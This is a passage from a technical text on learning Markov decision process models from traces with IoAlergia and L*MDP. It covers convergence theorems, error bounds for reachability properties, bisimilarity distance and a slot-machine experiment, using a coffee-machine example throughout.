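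L\*MDP estimates transition probabilities only from the representative's counts, while IoAlergia pools the counts of merged nodes. In the coffee log, IoAlergia estimated the chance of coffee as 95/121, whereas L\*MDP would use 79/100 from the same data. Using only the representative's counts wastes some observations, but it means that a row in the wrong group cannot distort the probabilities. Such a row can still cause a transition to lead to the wrong state.

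As more tests come in, the algorithm also removes rows and columns that it no longer needs. It can remove a row if the row is compatible with exactly one representative and nothing observed after the row contradicts the match. It can remove a column if the table remains consistent without it, since the algorithm may have added the column only because of a chance difference in an early round.

### Marking what the tests have not covered

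In the L\*MDP hypothesis, an input that is not complete at a representative leads with probability 1 to an extra state labelled chaos, which no input can leave.

To see how this helps, suppose that L\*MDP starts from the log of 200 customers and treats an input as complete after 50 observations. With the letters from the prefix tree, the table is:

| Node | Row | After the button | After a coin |
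|---|---|---|---|
| A (init) | short | no data | beep 200 |
| B (beep) | short | coffee 79, init 21 | beep 100 |
| C (coffee) | short | no data | no data |
| E (beep, jammed) | short | beep 100 | no data |
| D (init, after a reset) | long | no data | beep 21 |
| G (beep, after a press at E) | long | no data | no data |

At first, L\*MDP makes the same mistake as IoAlergia. G has no data, so it is compatible with both B and E. L\*MDP groups it with B, which has more observations, so in the hypothesis the button repairs a jammed machine. But the hypothesis also sends four inputs to chaos: the button at A, a coin at E and both inputs at C. The table shows that G's inputs are incomplete too, so the next tests can try them. After 50 button presses at G, each followed by a beep, G no longer matches B, because the button never produced a beep at B. L\*MDP then groups G with E, which removes the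 repair from the model.

In an unfinished model, a run that enters chaos never reaches the state labelled bad, so the model checker counts it as safe. Asking for the probability of reaching either bad or chaos gives a more cautious answer.

### Choosing the next inputs

A refine query collects all incomplete combinations of row and column and arranges them in a tree. Each test resets the environment and follows a path down the tree, choosing each input at random from those the tree contains at the current point. The environment's outputs determine which branch comes next. The test ends when it reaches the end of a branch or when an output takes it outside the tree. Because outputs are random, the query does not require a particular trace, and observing any rare trace in the tree is useful.

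At first, one test in 16 in the coffee example reaches G and presses the button there, no more than with purely random inputs. A batch of 300 tests, the size that Tappler and colleagues used for a small grid world, would contain about 19 such presses. The share rises as tests fill the other gaps. Once only G's inputs are incomplete, every test goes directly to G, and half of them press the button.

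Choosing inputs well cannot make unlikely outputs more common. On the original coffee machine, two failed payments in a row have a probability of 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. Observing a particular input 100 times after two such failures takes about 2,500 tests even if every test chooses the right inputs. With random inputs, it takes about 80,000 tests, 32 times as many. A failure that occurs once in a million steps still takes many tests to observe if no input makes it more likely.

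Refine queries improve the existing table, while equivalence queries look for behaviour that it misses. If chaos is still reachable, the algorithm skips the search, since the hypothesis is known to be incomplete, and continues with refine tests. Otherwise it runs tests that work as follows:

1. The test picks a random target among the states of the hypothesis.
2. At each step, it sends a random input with probability p_rand. The rest of the time, it sends the input that gives the best chance of reaching the target according to the hypothesis.
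3. If the environment returns an output that the hypothesis considers impossible, the test has found a counterexample.
4. Otherwise the test stops with probability p_stop. If it continues and has reached the target, or can no longer reach it, it picks a new one.

The inputs in step 2 come from a scheduler that maximises the probability of reaching the target, so the model checking methods later used to assess the finished model can also guide its construction. The scheduler takes the test efficiently to distant states, but random inputs are just as necessary. On the machine with the dry pump, a scheduler targeting beep or coffee always inserts a coin at init. The test would press the button first, which makes the pump run dry, only if it chose that input at random.

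Tappler and colleagues set both probabilities to 0.25. With these values, an equivalence test lasts four steps on average, unless a counterexample ends it sooner, and about one in 240 lasts 20 steps or more. A developer who cares about events after 20 or 50 steps may want a lower p_stop, so more tests last that long.

Step 3 finds only outputs that the hypothesis rules out. On the dry machine, the three-state hypothesis allows both coffee and a reset, so no single test can refute it. So if the tests find nothing, the algorithm compares the hypothesis with all the stored traces. For each trace and input with enough data, it checks whether the counts differ from those of the representative that the trace leads to. With 100 observations on each side, frequencies of 0.8 and 0.5 differ just enough for this check to reveal the dry pump.

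When an equivalence test finds a counterexample, the algorithm repeats it to collect more data. It then adds the counterexample's prefixes to the short rows, as the exact algorithm does.

### When to stop

A failed search for counterexamples is a weak reason to stop, because more data might reveal one in the next round. L\*MDP instead measures how many traces it can assign to a state without ambiguity:

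r_unamb = (traces in the table that are compatible with exactly one representative) / (all traces in the table).

In the coffee log, A, B, C, D and E each fit one representative, while G fits both B and E. The share that fits exactly one is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

The algorithm stops when it has completed a minimum number of rounds, chaos is unreachable, and the share has reached a chosen threshold. It also stops after a maximum number of rounds, even if the other conditions are not met. For the grid worlds, Tappler and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99, a minimum of 500 rounds and a maximum of 4,000.

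The rule measures how clearly the known traces fall into groups, not how accurate the model is. If the 70% row in the earlier example is the representative, all three beep rows fit only its state, so they count as unambiguous even if they belong to three different states. The minimum number of rounds makes this less likely, because the threshold shrinks as data accumulate. The share of unambiguous traces also doesn't fall when the tests have never reached some part of the environment, because traces from there are not in the table.

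### How the learner affects accuracy

L\*MDP and IoAlergia can produce different models from similar amounts of data, even though they use the same formula to compare frequencies. DES-Lab's AALpy library includes both algorithms.

One reason is how they treat rare outputs. Suppose an input causes a failure with probability 0.01 in one state and never in another. At α = 0.05, the frequencies alone distinguish these states only after about 74,000 observations of each. L\*MDP separates them as soon as both cells are complete and the first failure has occurred, which is a large advantage when checking a safety property. After 300 observations in the faulty state, the probability of having seen at least one failure is 95%.

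The same rule can also split one state into two. If two traces lead to the same faulty state and each has 100 observations, there is a 46% chance that only one of them shows a failure. The model then contains two copies of the state, one of which appears never to fail. With 1,000 observations each, the chance falls below one in 10,000. Raising the minimum for completeness therefore reduces false splits but requires more tests.

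IoAlergia compares everything recorded below two nodes, while L\*MDP compares only the continuations in its columns and can collect more data for each of them. But L\*MDP misses any difference that appears only with another continuation until a counterexample adds the right column.

L\*MDP can also correct mistakes more easily than IoAlergia, which never undoes a merge. It groups the rows from scratch in every round, so it can separate two rows after 500 observations that looked alike after 50, or rejoin rows that it had wrongly split into two copies of one state.

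Better traces alone do not explain the gain in accuracy. When Tappler and colleagues gave IoAlergia the traces that L\*MDP had collected, it often learned less accurate models than it did from random inputs. One possible reason is that L\*MDP ends many tests based on what it has just observed, while IoAlergia assumes that a trace's length does not depend on its content.

These advantages require an environment that the learner can reset thousands of times. Resetting a program in a simulator may take milliseconds, but a coffee machine that jams permanently has to be repaired or replaced after every jam. The reset must also restore everything that affects later behaviour. If a machine shows init after a reset but its pump is still dry, some tests start in a different state from others, and the counts for the first row combine results from both states.

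## What the convergence theorems promise

Both learners make mistakes on small datasets, such as the false repair in the coffee model. Mao and colleagues proved that these mistakes disappear for IoAlergia as the data grow without limit, and Tappler and colleagues proved the same for L\*MDP, but neither proof gives the amount of data needed.

### The two theorems

Suppose the environment is a deterministic MDP M. Some of its states may behave identically, so let M/∼ be the smaller MDP that combines them.

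In 2016, Mao and colleagues considered an endless supply of independent traces with inputs chosen uniformly at random. At each step, recording stops with a fixed probability. Let M_N be the model that IoAlergia learns from the first N traces with ε = N^(−r). If r is greater than 2, then

P(M_N has the same structure as M/∼ for all but finitely many N) = 1.

So with probability one, there is a sample size beyond which the structure is always right. If r is only known to be at least 1, the result guarantees only that the probability of a correct structure at sample size N tends to 1, so mistakes might keep recurring as N grows.

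The L\*MDP theorem has the same form, with α = n^(−r), where r is greater than 2 and n is the number of sampled traces. Its wording is slightly stronger, because the learned model is supposed to be isomorphic to the smallest correct MDP, meaning identical except for state names. Estimated probabilities are rarely exact at any sample size, however, and Tappler and colleagues prove only that the structure is right after finitely many traces and that the estimated probabilities then converge to the true ones.

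### From structure to probabilities

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes properties of a single run. Its formulas combine labels with "and", "not", "next" and "until", which is enough to express bounded reachability and both kinds of until property. For every LTL property φ, Mao and colleagues proved that if r is greater than 2, then with probability one

Pmax(φ) in M_N → Pmax(φ) in M, and Pmin(φ) in M_N → Pmin(φ) in M.

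Their argument needs only the right structure and converging transition probabilities, so it also works for L\*MDP.

The backward recursion for a bounded property uses only sums, products and maxima, so small errors in the transition probabilities cause small errors in the result. In the original coffee machine, if the model gives coffee a probability of p, Pmax(F≤4 coffee) is 1 − (1 − p)², which approaches 0.96 as p approaches 0.8.

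When a property has no step limit, a tiny error in a transition probability can change the property's probability from 0 to 1. Suppose a jammed machine never makes coffee, but the learned model gives each button press a one-in-a-million chance of repairing it. In the model, a customer who keeps pressing gets coffee with probability 1. The model must therefore have the right structure, which here means no repair transition. The general proof combines the MDP with an automaton that tracks the property, so that Pmax(φ) becomes the maximum probability of reaching certain states. Once the structure is right, this maximum varies continuously with the remaining probabilities.

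Convergence for bounded properties can also hold when some variables are hidden. Mao and colleagues stated in 2011 that, for Markov chains, the probabilities of bounded LTL properties converge even if the source is not deterministic. They gave no such theorem for MDPs. In 2016 they mentioned preliminary experiments in which deterministic MDPs learned from non-deterministic systems could not capture all the relevant properties.

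Convergence also happens separately for each property, so a dataset that is large enough for one may be too small for another. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. If the learned model gives heads a probability of 0.51, it puts the probability that at least 50.5% of 100 tosses are heads at 0.54, when the true value is 0.46. For 40,000 tosses, the model gives 0.98, and the true value is 0.02. More data would correct both estimates, but the one for 40,000 tosses needs a much more accurate model.

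### Formulas with probabilities inside them

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a branching-time logic, so its formulas can describe the possible futures from each state along a run. For example, a PCTL formula can express that the agent will reach, within five steps, a state from which the probability of a crash is above 0.1. The convergence result does not extend to such nested formulas.

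Mao and colleagues give a counterexample with four states. The system moves from the start to a second state, and from there to either of two final states with probability 0.5 each. Only one final state is labelled a. The formula requires that after one step, the probability of eventually seeing a is exactly 0.5. This holds with probability 1 in the true system, but with probability 0 in a model where the 0.5 is estimated as 0.501.

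More data makes this problem worse. The chance of an exactly even split is about 2.5% for 1,000 observations and about 0.25% for 100,000. Replacing "exactly 0.5" with "at least 0.5" does not help, because the estimate can fall on either side of the true value. The verdict on a simple pass-or-fail requirement, such as a crash probability of at most 0.01, may also keep changing if the true value is exactly 0.01, even though the estimated probability converges.

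### Why the structure eventually settles

The proof has to rule out two kinds of mistake: separating nodes that belong together and merging nodes that do not.

By the union bound, the probability of at least one false separation is at most the sum of the error probabilities of all the relevant tests. The number of these tests grows at most in proportion to the sample size N, and each goes wrong with a probability proportional to ε = N^(−r). The probability of at least one false separation is therefore at most c · N · N^(−r) = c · N^(1−r), for some constant c.

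By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. For r = 3, the sum is c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1.64c. For r = 2, it is c · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so r has to be greater than 2.

To avoid false merges, the test's threshold must shrink to zero as N grows. The number of observations at any given node grows in proportion to N, while ln(2/ε) grows only like ln N, so the threshold shrinks like √(ln N / N) and eventually falls below any real difference.

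However, a growing tree always has nodes near its leaves with almost no data. Mao and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that Carrasco and Oncina's earlier proof for Alergia had overlooked these nodes. The 2016 proof avoids the problem because only finitely many pairs of nodes need to be told apart. If the environment has m states, a fixed part of the tree contains all of them and their transitions, and any difference between two states shows up within m² further steps. All the nodes in that part and within those steps eventually have enough data.

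The L\*MDP proof uses the same ideas for a finite set of important rows in the table. With |O| possible outputs, it bounds the probability of a wrong comparison by 4 · |O| · n · α, which also has a finite sum when r is greater than 2. The proof must also show that the equivalence tests eventually expose a wrong structure. If the environment has m states and the hypothesis has at most m, any difference between them shows up in some test of at most m² + 1 inputs. Every such test that can occur has a positive probability under random testing, so the learner will eventually run one that shows the difference.

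This can take a very long time. For a machine with four states and two inputs, the bound is 17 inputs. With a stopping probability of 0.25, a particular sequence of 17 random inputs comes up about once in 13 million tests, even if every output along the way is certain. Most differences show up much sooner, although the theorem does not depend on that.

### What the data must be like

The theorems rest on four assumptions:

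- **The environment is a finite deterministic MDP.** Its rules must also stay the same throughout data collection.
- **Every input keeps being tried.** The fair scheduler that Mao and colleagues required in 2012 ensures this, but the 2016 proof also requires the observations at each node to grow at least in proportion to N.
- **The runs are independent.** Each run starts again from the initial state, so one long uninterrupted log does not qualify.
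- **The runs have no maximum length.** If every recording stops after 20 steps, the learner can never see behaviour that first appears at step 21.

The second assumption matters for an agent that explores less as it improves. If the agent tries an unusual input with probability 1/N in its Nth run, it will try the input infinitely often, but only about ln N times in the first N runs. With ε = N^(−r), the threshold for comparing two nodes with this many observations each tends to √(2r). When r is greater than 2, this limit is above 2, so the test would never separate the nodes.

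### From the theorems to a real run

The user cannot tell when the learned structure has become correct. Suppose each coin has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming one machine, while an otherwise identical machine never jams. After 100,000 coins, there is a 90% chance that the first machine has not jammed either, in which case the data from the two machines look the same. L\*MDP's stopping rule cannot distinguish them either.

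The L\*MDP theorem applies to a simpler algorithm than the one Tappler and colleagues tested. In the proof, equivalence tests always choose inputs uniformly at random and do not stop at the first counterexample. The learner never trims the table, treats an input as complete after one observation and has no stopping rule. It also ranks rows in a fixed alphabetical order instead of by how much data they have. Tappler and colleagues found that ranking by data gave more accurate models, but it would have complicated the proof. The proof extends easily to requiring a small constant number of observations instead of one.

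The 2019 experiments also used different significance levels from those in the theorems. For IoAlergia, they used 10,000/N, where N is the total length of the traces. This satisfies only the weaker version of the IoAlergia theorem. For L\*MDP, they used a fixed α of 0.05, which performed better in practice but does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

The table shows why users might prefer these settings. The last column gives the number of observations needed at each node to distinguish a frequency of 0.8 from one of 0.7 when N is 100,000.

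| Significance level | Long-run guarantee for IoAlergia | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| N^(−r), with r just above 2 | Always right from some sample size on | 4,700 |
| 1/N | Probability of being right tends to 1 | 2,400 |
| 10,000/N | Probability of being right tends to 1 | 600 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | None | 740 |

Mao and colleagues warn that the very small values required for the stronger guarantee may produce models that are much too small when the dataset is limited.

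With a fixed level, the threshold shrinks at the same rate as the random variation, so more data does not make false separations rarer. They are rare enough that a fixed level can still work well in practice, though mistakes may recur indefinitely.

### How many traces are enough?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory addresses this question. A PAC result gives a number of samples after which the model's error is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This number should grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

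Michael Kearns and colleagues proved in 1994 that any efficient learner for probabilistic automata could also learn noisy parity, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Efficient learning is therefore probably impossible for these automata in general. In one example of noisy parity, 30 lights turn on or off at random, one after another, followed by an alarm. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if an odd number of lights in a hidden subset are on, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A small automaton can describe this system because it needs to remember little more than whether the count so far is odd or even.

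State merging would have great difficulty finding that automaton. The odd and even states behave identically until the alarm, and each complete pattern of lights occurs in only about one in a billion traces. With a million traces, almost every pattern appears at most once, so the compatibility test finds no difference. A learner that could set the lights itself would have a much easier task. It could turn on one light at a time and repeat each setting until it was clear whether the alarm's frequency had changed.

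Alexander Clark and Franck Thollard obtained a positive result in 2004 by assuming that any two states differ by at least μ, the distinguishability, in the probability they give to some sequence. According to the review in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025), the complexity of learning then depends polynomially on 1/μ. This does not solve the problem with the lights, where μ is at most about 1.5 in a billion. In 2008, Jorge Castro and Ricard Gavaldà published a version that does not require μ to be known in advance. The streaming algorithm by Baumgartner and Verwer continues this work, again for automata without inputs.

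These results are hard to transfer to model checking. Mao and colleagues explain that existing PAC results for probabilistic automata measure error over finite strings, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while LTL properties concern infinite runs. Between the fair coin and the model that gives heads a probability of 0.51, the divergence grows by about 0.0002 per toss, so it is infinite over an infinite run. Other measures have similar problems. The difficulty is less serious for events within k steps, because the divergence over k steps is finite as long as the model gives a positive probability to everything that can happen.

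Reinforcement learning researchers have come closer to a finite-sample result with inputs by studying regular decision processes, in which the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the state of a finite automaton. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) builds on methods for learning probabilistic automata. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), Cipollone and colleagues extended this approach to fixed datasets in 2023. Their method learns an automaton, then a policy. Its PAC bound depends on μ and on how well the data-collecting policy covers the relevant behaviour.

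In these environments, μ can shrink exponentially with the number of states. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where a signal at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end. The usual measure compares the probabilities of individual sequences, which become exponentially less likely as the corridor gets longer. The paper's method instead compares the probabilities of sets of sequences, such as all those that contain a particular observation. This makes the measured difference exponentially larger in the maze, but the user must choose a suitable family of sets, and the method still assumes a minimum difference.

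The bound by Cipollone and colleagues limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. It does not give the number of traces that IoAlergia or L\*MDP needs to estimate Pmax(F≤k bad) to within, say, 0.01. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* points out that the bound also has a condition that cannot be verified from the data alone, because it concerns models that the dataset fails to separate. Coverage is a problem even when the states are known. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a single untried action can completely change the value of an MDP.

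## How model errors change reachability and until probabilities

A model learned from finitely many traces always has some error in its probabilities. If the error is small after every possible history, predictions about the next k steps are also close to the truth, and a short calculation shows how close. This guarantee does not extend to predictions without a step limit.

### The bound for k steps

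Suppose the coffee machine outputs coffee with probability 0.8 and init with probability 0.2, while the learned model has 0.7 and 0.3. The two distributions overlap by 0.7 on coffee and 0.2 on init, so their total variation distance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outputs. In general, if p(o) is the true probability of output o and p̂(o) is the model's, the distance is 1 − Σ min(p(o), p̂(o)).

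Now suppose that this distance is at most ε after every history and input. In the product formula for a trace's probability, the scheduler's factors are the same in the model and in reality, so the smaller of the trace's two probabilities is at least

∏ for j = 1 to k of s(history before step j)(iⱼ) · min(pⱼ, p̂ⱼ).

To get the overlap for whole traces, we add this up over all traces of k steps, starting with the last step. For each input, the minima add up to at least 1 − ε, and the scheduler's probabilities add up to 1. Each step therefore contributes a factor of at least 1 − ε, and the total overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. So for any event E that k steps are enough to decide,

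|P(E) − P̂(E)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This covers F≤k and U≤k. The bound is always below kε, and close to it when kε is small.

| ε | 11 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound for Markov chains and notes that it extends to MDPs if one considers every policy. It also shows that no smaller bound works in general. If one state never leads to a hazard and another leads to it with probability ε at each step, the two states' chances of reaching the hazard within k steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

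The bound also applies to Pmax. Under the scheduler that maximizes the probability in the real environment, the model's probability differs from the real one by at most the bound, so the model's Pmax can't be lower than the true Pmax by more than that. Swapping the model and the real environment in this argument shows that it can't be higher by more than the bound either. The same argument with minimizing schedulers covers Pmin.

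If a developer picks the policy that is safest in the model, its real risk exceeds the predicted risk by at most the bound. But its real risk may exceed that of the truly safest policy by up to twice the bound, because the model can underestimate the risk of the chosen policy and overestimate the risk of the truly safest one. Lobel and Parr (2024) give this argument for rewards in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

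The simulation lemma in Lobel and Parr's title is a reinforcement learning result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It bounds the error in an agent's total reward when later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right, the error is at most γε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 99 out of a maximum total of 100, so it is almost useless. Lobel and Parr reduced it to about 50 by tracking the overlap, and showed that no tighter bound is possible. The older proof effectively adds a new error of ε at every step, even for runs in which the model and reality have already diverged. Errors in total reward grow faster than errors in the probability of a single event, because one early mistake can affect the reward at every later step.

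These are worst cases, and the actual error is often much smaller. If the model gives coffee a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.8, its Pmax(F≤4 coffee) is 0.956 instead of 0.96, an error of 0.004, or about a tenth of the bound. Still, reaching ε = 0.01 takes a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 observations are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and the bound requires this accuracy for every input in every state.

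An absolute error bound of 0.01 may also be too loose for a rare hazard. If the true probability of an accident is 0.001, a model in which that probability is 0 is well within the bound.

### Why unbounded properties are different

Suppose that at each step an agent moves to a hazard with probability 0.001, moves to permanent safety with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. The two exits are equally likely, so the agent eventually reaches the hazard with probability 0.5. If the learned model gives the hazard exit probability 0.002 instead, the computed probability of reaching the hazard rises to 0.002/0.003, or about 0.67, although the total variation distance between the true and learned transition distributions is only 0.001.

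| Step limit | True probability of the hazard | Model's probability | Difference | k-step bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0197 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 |

A smaller error can change the result just as much if the exits are rarer. If both exits have a probability of one in a million, an error of one in a million causes the same change from 0.5 to 0.67. For any ε above 0, some environment has exits this rare, so no bound that depends only on ε works for all environments. For any one environment, the probabilities computed from the model still converge once the model's structure is right, but how accurate the model must be depends on the environment's rarest relevant transitions.

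The result in this example depends on the ratio of the two exit probabilities. If the model's hazard exit probability is 10% too high and its safe exit probability is 10% too low, the computed probability of reaching the hazard is 0.55. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, and therefore about 100,000 observations.

The k-step bound is still useful for the many unbounded properties that are decided quickly. If a run of the real environment is still undecided after k steps with probability at most r, the model's error is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ + r. For a customer who has already paid, one press of the button decides whether coffee comes before a reset. If the model's probability for that step is 0.7 instead of 0.8, its error in (not init) U coffee is 0.1, with or without a step limit.

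### When the learner merges the wrong states

So far the errors have been in the probabilities. A false merge can cause a much larger error that does not shrink as the counts grow.

Suppose input a leads to state X and input b leads to state Y, and both states show the same output. The next input reaches the target with probability 0.9 from X and 0.1 from Y. If the learner merges X and Y with equal counts, the next input reaches the target from the merged state with probability 0.5.

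| | True value | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax(F≤2 target) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pmin(F≤2 target) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the target is a hazard, the model understates the risk from the worst agent by 0.4, so a developer might approve an environment that is too dangerous. The model also overstates the risk from the most careful agent. It assigns a and b the same risk, so a planner that uses it has no reason to prefer b. If the planner chooses a, the real risk is 0.9.

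With unequal counts, the result also depends on how the agent that collected the data chose its actions. If there are three times as many observations at Y as at X, IoAlergia's pooled estimate is 0.3, while L\*MDP, with Y as the representative, gets 0.1. A cautious agent that rarely chose action a at X would therefore make the action look safe.

At IoAlergia's usual ε of 0.05, the Hoeffding test normally separates states as different as X and Y after about 12 observations of each. But suppose one state leads to a hazard with probability 0.02 per step and otherwise loops back to itself, while another never leads to the hazard. The test then needs about 18,400 observations of each state to separate them. If the learner merges them with equal counts, the merged state leads to the hazard with probability 0.01 per step. Starting from the dangerous state, the model's probability of reaching the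 hazard within 50 steps is then 0.39, while the true probability is 0.64.

False merges can also make Pmax too high, as the false repair of the jammed coffee machine did.

The k-step bound still holds for a model with false merges, but ε must be large enough to cover the error at the merged state, which a good average fit to the data does not guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error under the data-collecting policy and adds a term for the difference between that policy and the one under evaluation. The scheduler that makes a hazard most likely may behave very differently from the agent that produced the logs.

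Small differences between neighbouring states can also add up. Bian and Abate construct a sequence of states in which each state is within 1/N of the next, but the first always leads to the target and the last never does. With N = 100, neighbours differ by 0.01, yet two starting states that lead to opposite ends of the sequence have probabilities of 1 and 0 of reaching the target within two steps. L\*MDP avoids such sequences by comparing every row directly with its representative.

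The example is also a counterexample to a bound on the k-step difference in *Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012). The paper's definition of approximate equivalence allows these chains, and its bound for the two starting states is about 0.045 when N = 100, but the true difference is 1.

They aimed to identify requirements whose verdict stays the same when the probabilities change slightly. For example, if the model gives a risk of 0.02 and the error is at most 0.02, a requirement that the risk be below 0.05 still holds. Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino proved a result of this kind in *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021), using a definition closer to Bian and Abate's. If a PCTL formula holds approximately in one state, it holds approximately in a similar state, with an error that grows only linearly with the number of steps.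 Allowing some tolerance in the thresholds avoids the problem with formulas that require a probability of exactly 0.5.

### Bisimilarity distance

Checking a few properties can miss errors that affect other properties. Bisimilarity distance compares the behaviour of two models as a whole. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if their first outputs differ. In *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*, Jaeger, Mao and colleagues define it for Markov chains with a discount factor λ. For MDPs, the definition also uses the input that gives the largest distance.

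If states q and r have different labels, d(q, r) = 1. Otherwise,

d(q, r) = λ · max over inputs i of min over pairings ω of Σ ω(q′, r′) · d(q′, r′).

A pairing ω matches the possible next states of q with those of r, keeping both sets of probabilities unchanged. The best pairing matches, as far as possible, states that behave alike. When the equation has several solutions, the distance is the smallest of them.

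In this example, the coffee machine has probability 0.8 and the model has 0.7. After a button press at beep, the best pairing matches identical outputs with probability 0.9 and coffee with init with probability 0.1. A coin then leads back to beep in both machines. With λ = 0.9, the distance at beep is d = 0.9 · (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 · d), or about 0.33. At the initial state, one coin earlier, it is 0.9 · 0.33, or about 0.30.

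The errors in individual properties are smaller. Pmax(F≤2 coffee) is off by 0.1, Pmax(F≤4 coffee) by 0.05, and the unbounded probability of coffee is 1 in both machines. With λ = 1, however, the distance is 1, because a customer who keeps buying coffee will eventually see different outputs from the two machines, even with the best pairing.

With discounting, a difference that first appears at step n is weighted by λⁿ. For λ = 0.9, the weight is 0.23 at step 14 and about 0.005 at step 50. Suppose two models agree for 13 steps, but a hazard always occurs at step 14 in one and never occurs in the other. Their distance is only 0.23, although F≤14 hazard has probability 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

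A discounted distance d still limits the error for events within k steps to d/λᵏ. With d = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, the error for 14 steps is at most 0.044. From 44 steps onwards, the limit is above 1 and gives no information.

Without discounting, the distance limits the error for every property, including unbounded ones, but it can be large even when the model's errors are tiny. Jaeger and colleagues compare a fair coin with a slightly biased one, both tossed forever. The undiscounted distance is 1 however small the bias, because the long-run share of heads distinguishes the two coins. The discounted distance goes to 0 as the bias does, but it does not limit errors in long-run properties. None of the distances they examined fully resolves this trade-off.

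They also point out that a symmetric distance is a poor measure for safety, because it treats overestimating and underestimating a risk the same. A model that gives 0.00001 when the true risk is 0 is slightly too cautious, but a model that gives 0 when the true risk is 0.00001 rules out a failure that can happen.

*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which the undiscounted distance between two states of a Markov chain is stable under small errors. The distance is the probability that two runs, one from each state, eventually show different labels when runs are paired to make this probability as small as possible. It is stable if some such pairing makes all the pairs whose labels never differ eventually meet in the same state. Otherwise, some pairs stay forever in separate states that behave alike,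 so even a tiny error, repeated indefinitely, can make their labels differ. In one example, the distance jumps from 0.05 to 1. Fatmi and colleagues implemented a polynomial-time test for stability in PRISM.

Small errors in a learned model's probabilities matter when a model checker shrinks the model by merging states that seem equivalent. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi and colleagues (2025) merged only states whose equivalence survives small errors. For one property of a communication protocol with 1,349 states, ordinary merging left 10 states, while the robust version left 711. Slightly more than half of the reduction therefore depended on the probabilities being exactly right. The k-step bound still applies to bounded properties, so the danger mainly affects long-run properties.

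### Hazards that never appear in the data

If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a jam, the jam probability could still be as high as 0.003 at the 95% confidence level, but IoAlergia and L\*MDP would both estimate it as 0.

The possible risk grows with the number of steps. If every step could cause a jam with probability 0.003, the chance of a jam within 20 steps would be 0.058. If L\*MDP treats an input as complete after 50 observations, the probability of an unseen output could still be about 0.06. At 0.06 per step, the chance of such an output within 20 steps would be about 0.7.

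Only uses of the same input in the same state count as trials, so even a log with a million steps may contain few of them. If the learner has merged two states by mistake, trials in the safe one provide no evidence about the dangerous one. The 95% confidence applies to each combination of state and input separately. For 95% confidence across 100 combinations at once, the limit rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

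The risk of an unseen jam over 20 steps is at most about 0.01 if the probability per step is at most about 0.0005. By the 3/n rule, establishing that bound takes about 6,000 trials without a jam for each combination. A developer interested in only one agent could instead run it 300 times for 20 steps each. If no jam occurs, the same rule limits the risk to about 0.01 without a model, though only for that agent's policy.

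## Experiments with state merging on known systems

The error bounds describe worst cases. To measure the errors in practice, researchers test IoAlergia on systems whose true behaviour they know. They write a model in PRISM, run it and give the learner only the traces. PRISM then calculates the same probabilities in the original model and the learned one, and any difference is the learner's error.

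Researchers know the true probabilities of an artificial system, but not those of a real one. They also choose the artificial system's outputs, and they usually select inputs at random and restart the system as often as they like. These conditions are close to those that the convergence theorems assume, so a failure in such an experiment is more informative than a success.

### A slot machine that shows its state

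In 2012, Mao and colleagues used a slot machine with three reels, each of which can show a lemon, grape, cherry, bar or apple. The player chooses which reel to spin next and can collect the prize after spinning every reel at least once. Three bars, three cherries or three grapes pay 10 coins, and other combinations pay 5, 2, 1 or nothing. The four versions of the machine allow at most 4, 6, 8 or 10 spins. The output shows all three reels and the number of spins so far.

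| Maximum spins | True states | Sequences | Learned states | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 437 | 5,832 | 436 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 437 | 23,246 | 437 | 29.9 |
| 6 | 867 | 5,779 | 866 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 1,297 | 23,054 | 1,297 | 66.1 |
| 10 | 1,727 | 46,241 | 1,725 | 142.5 |
| 10 | 1,727 | 72,250 | 1,727 | 184.0 |

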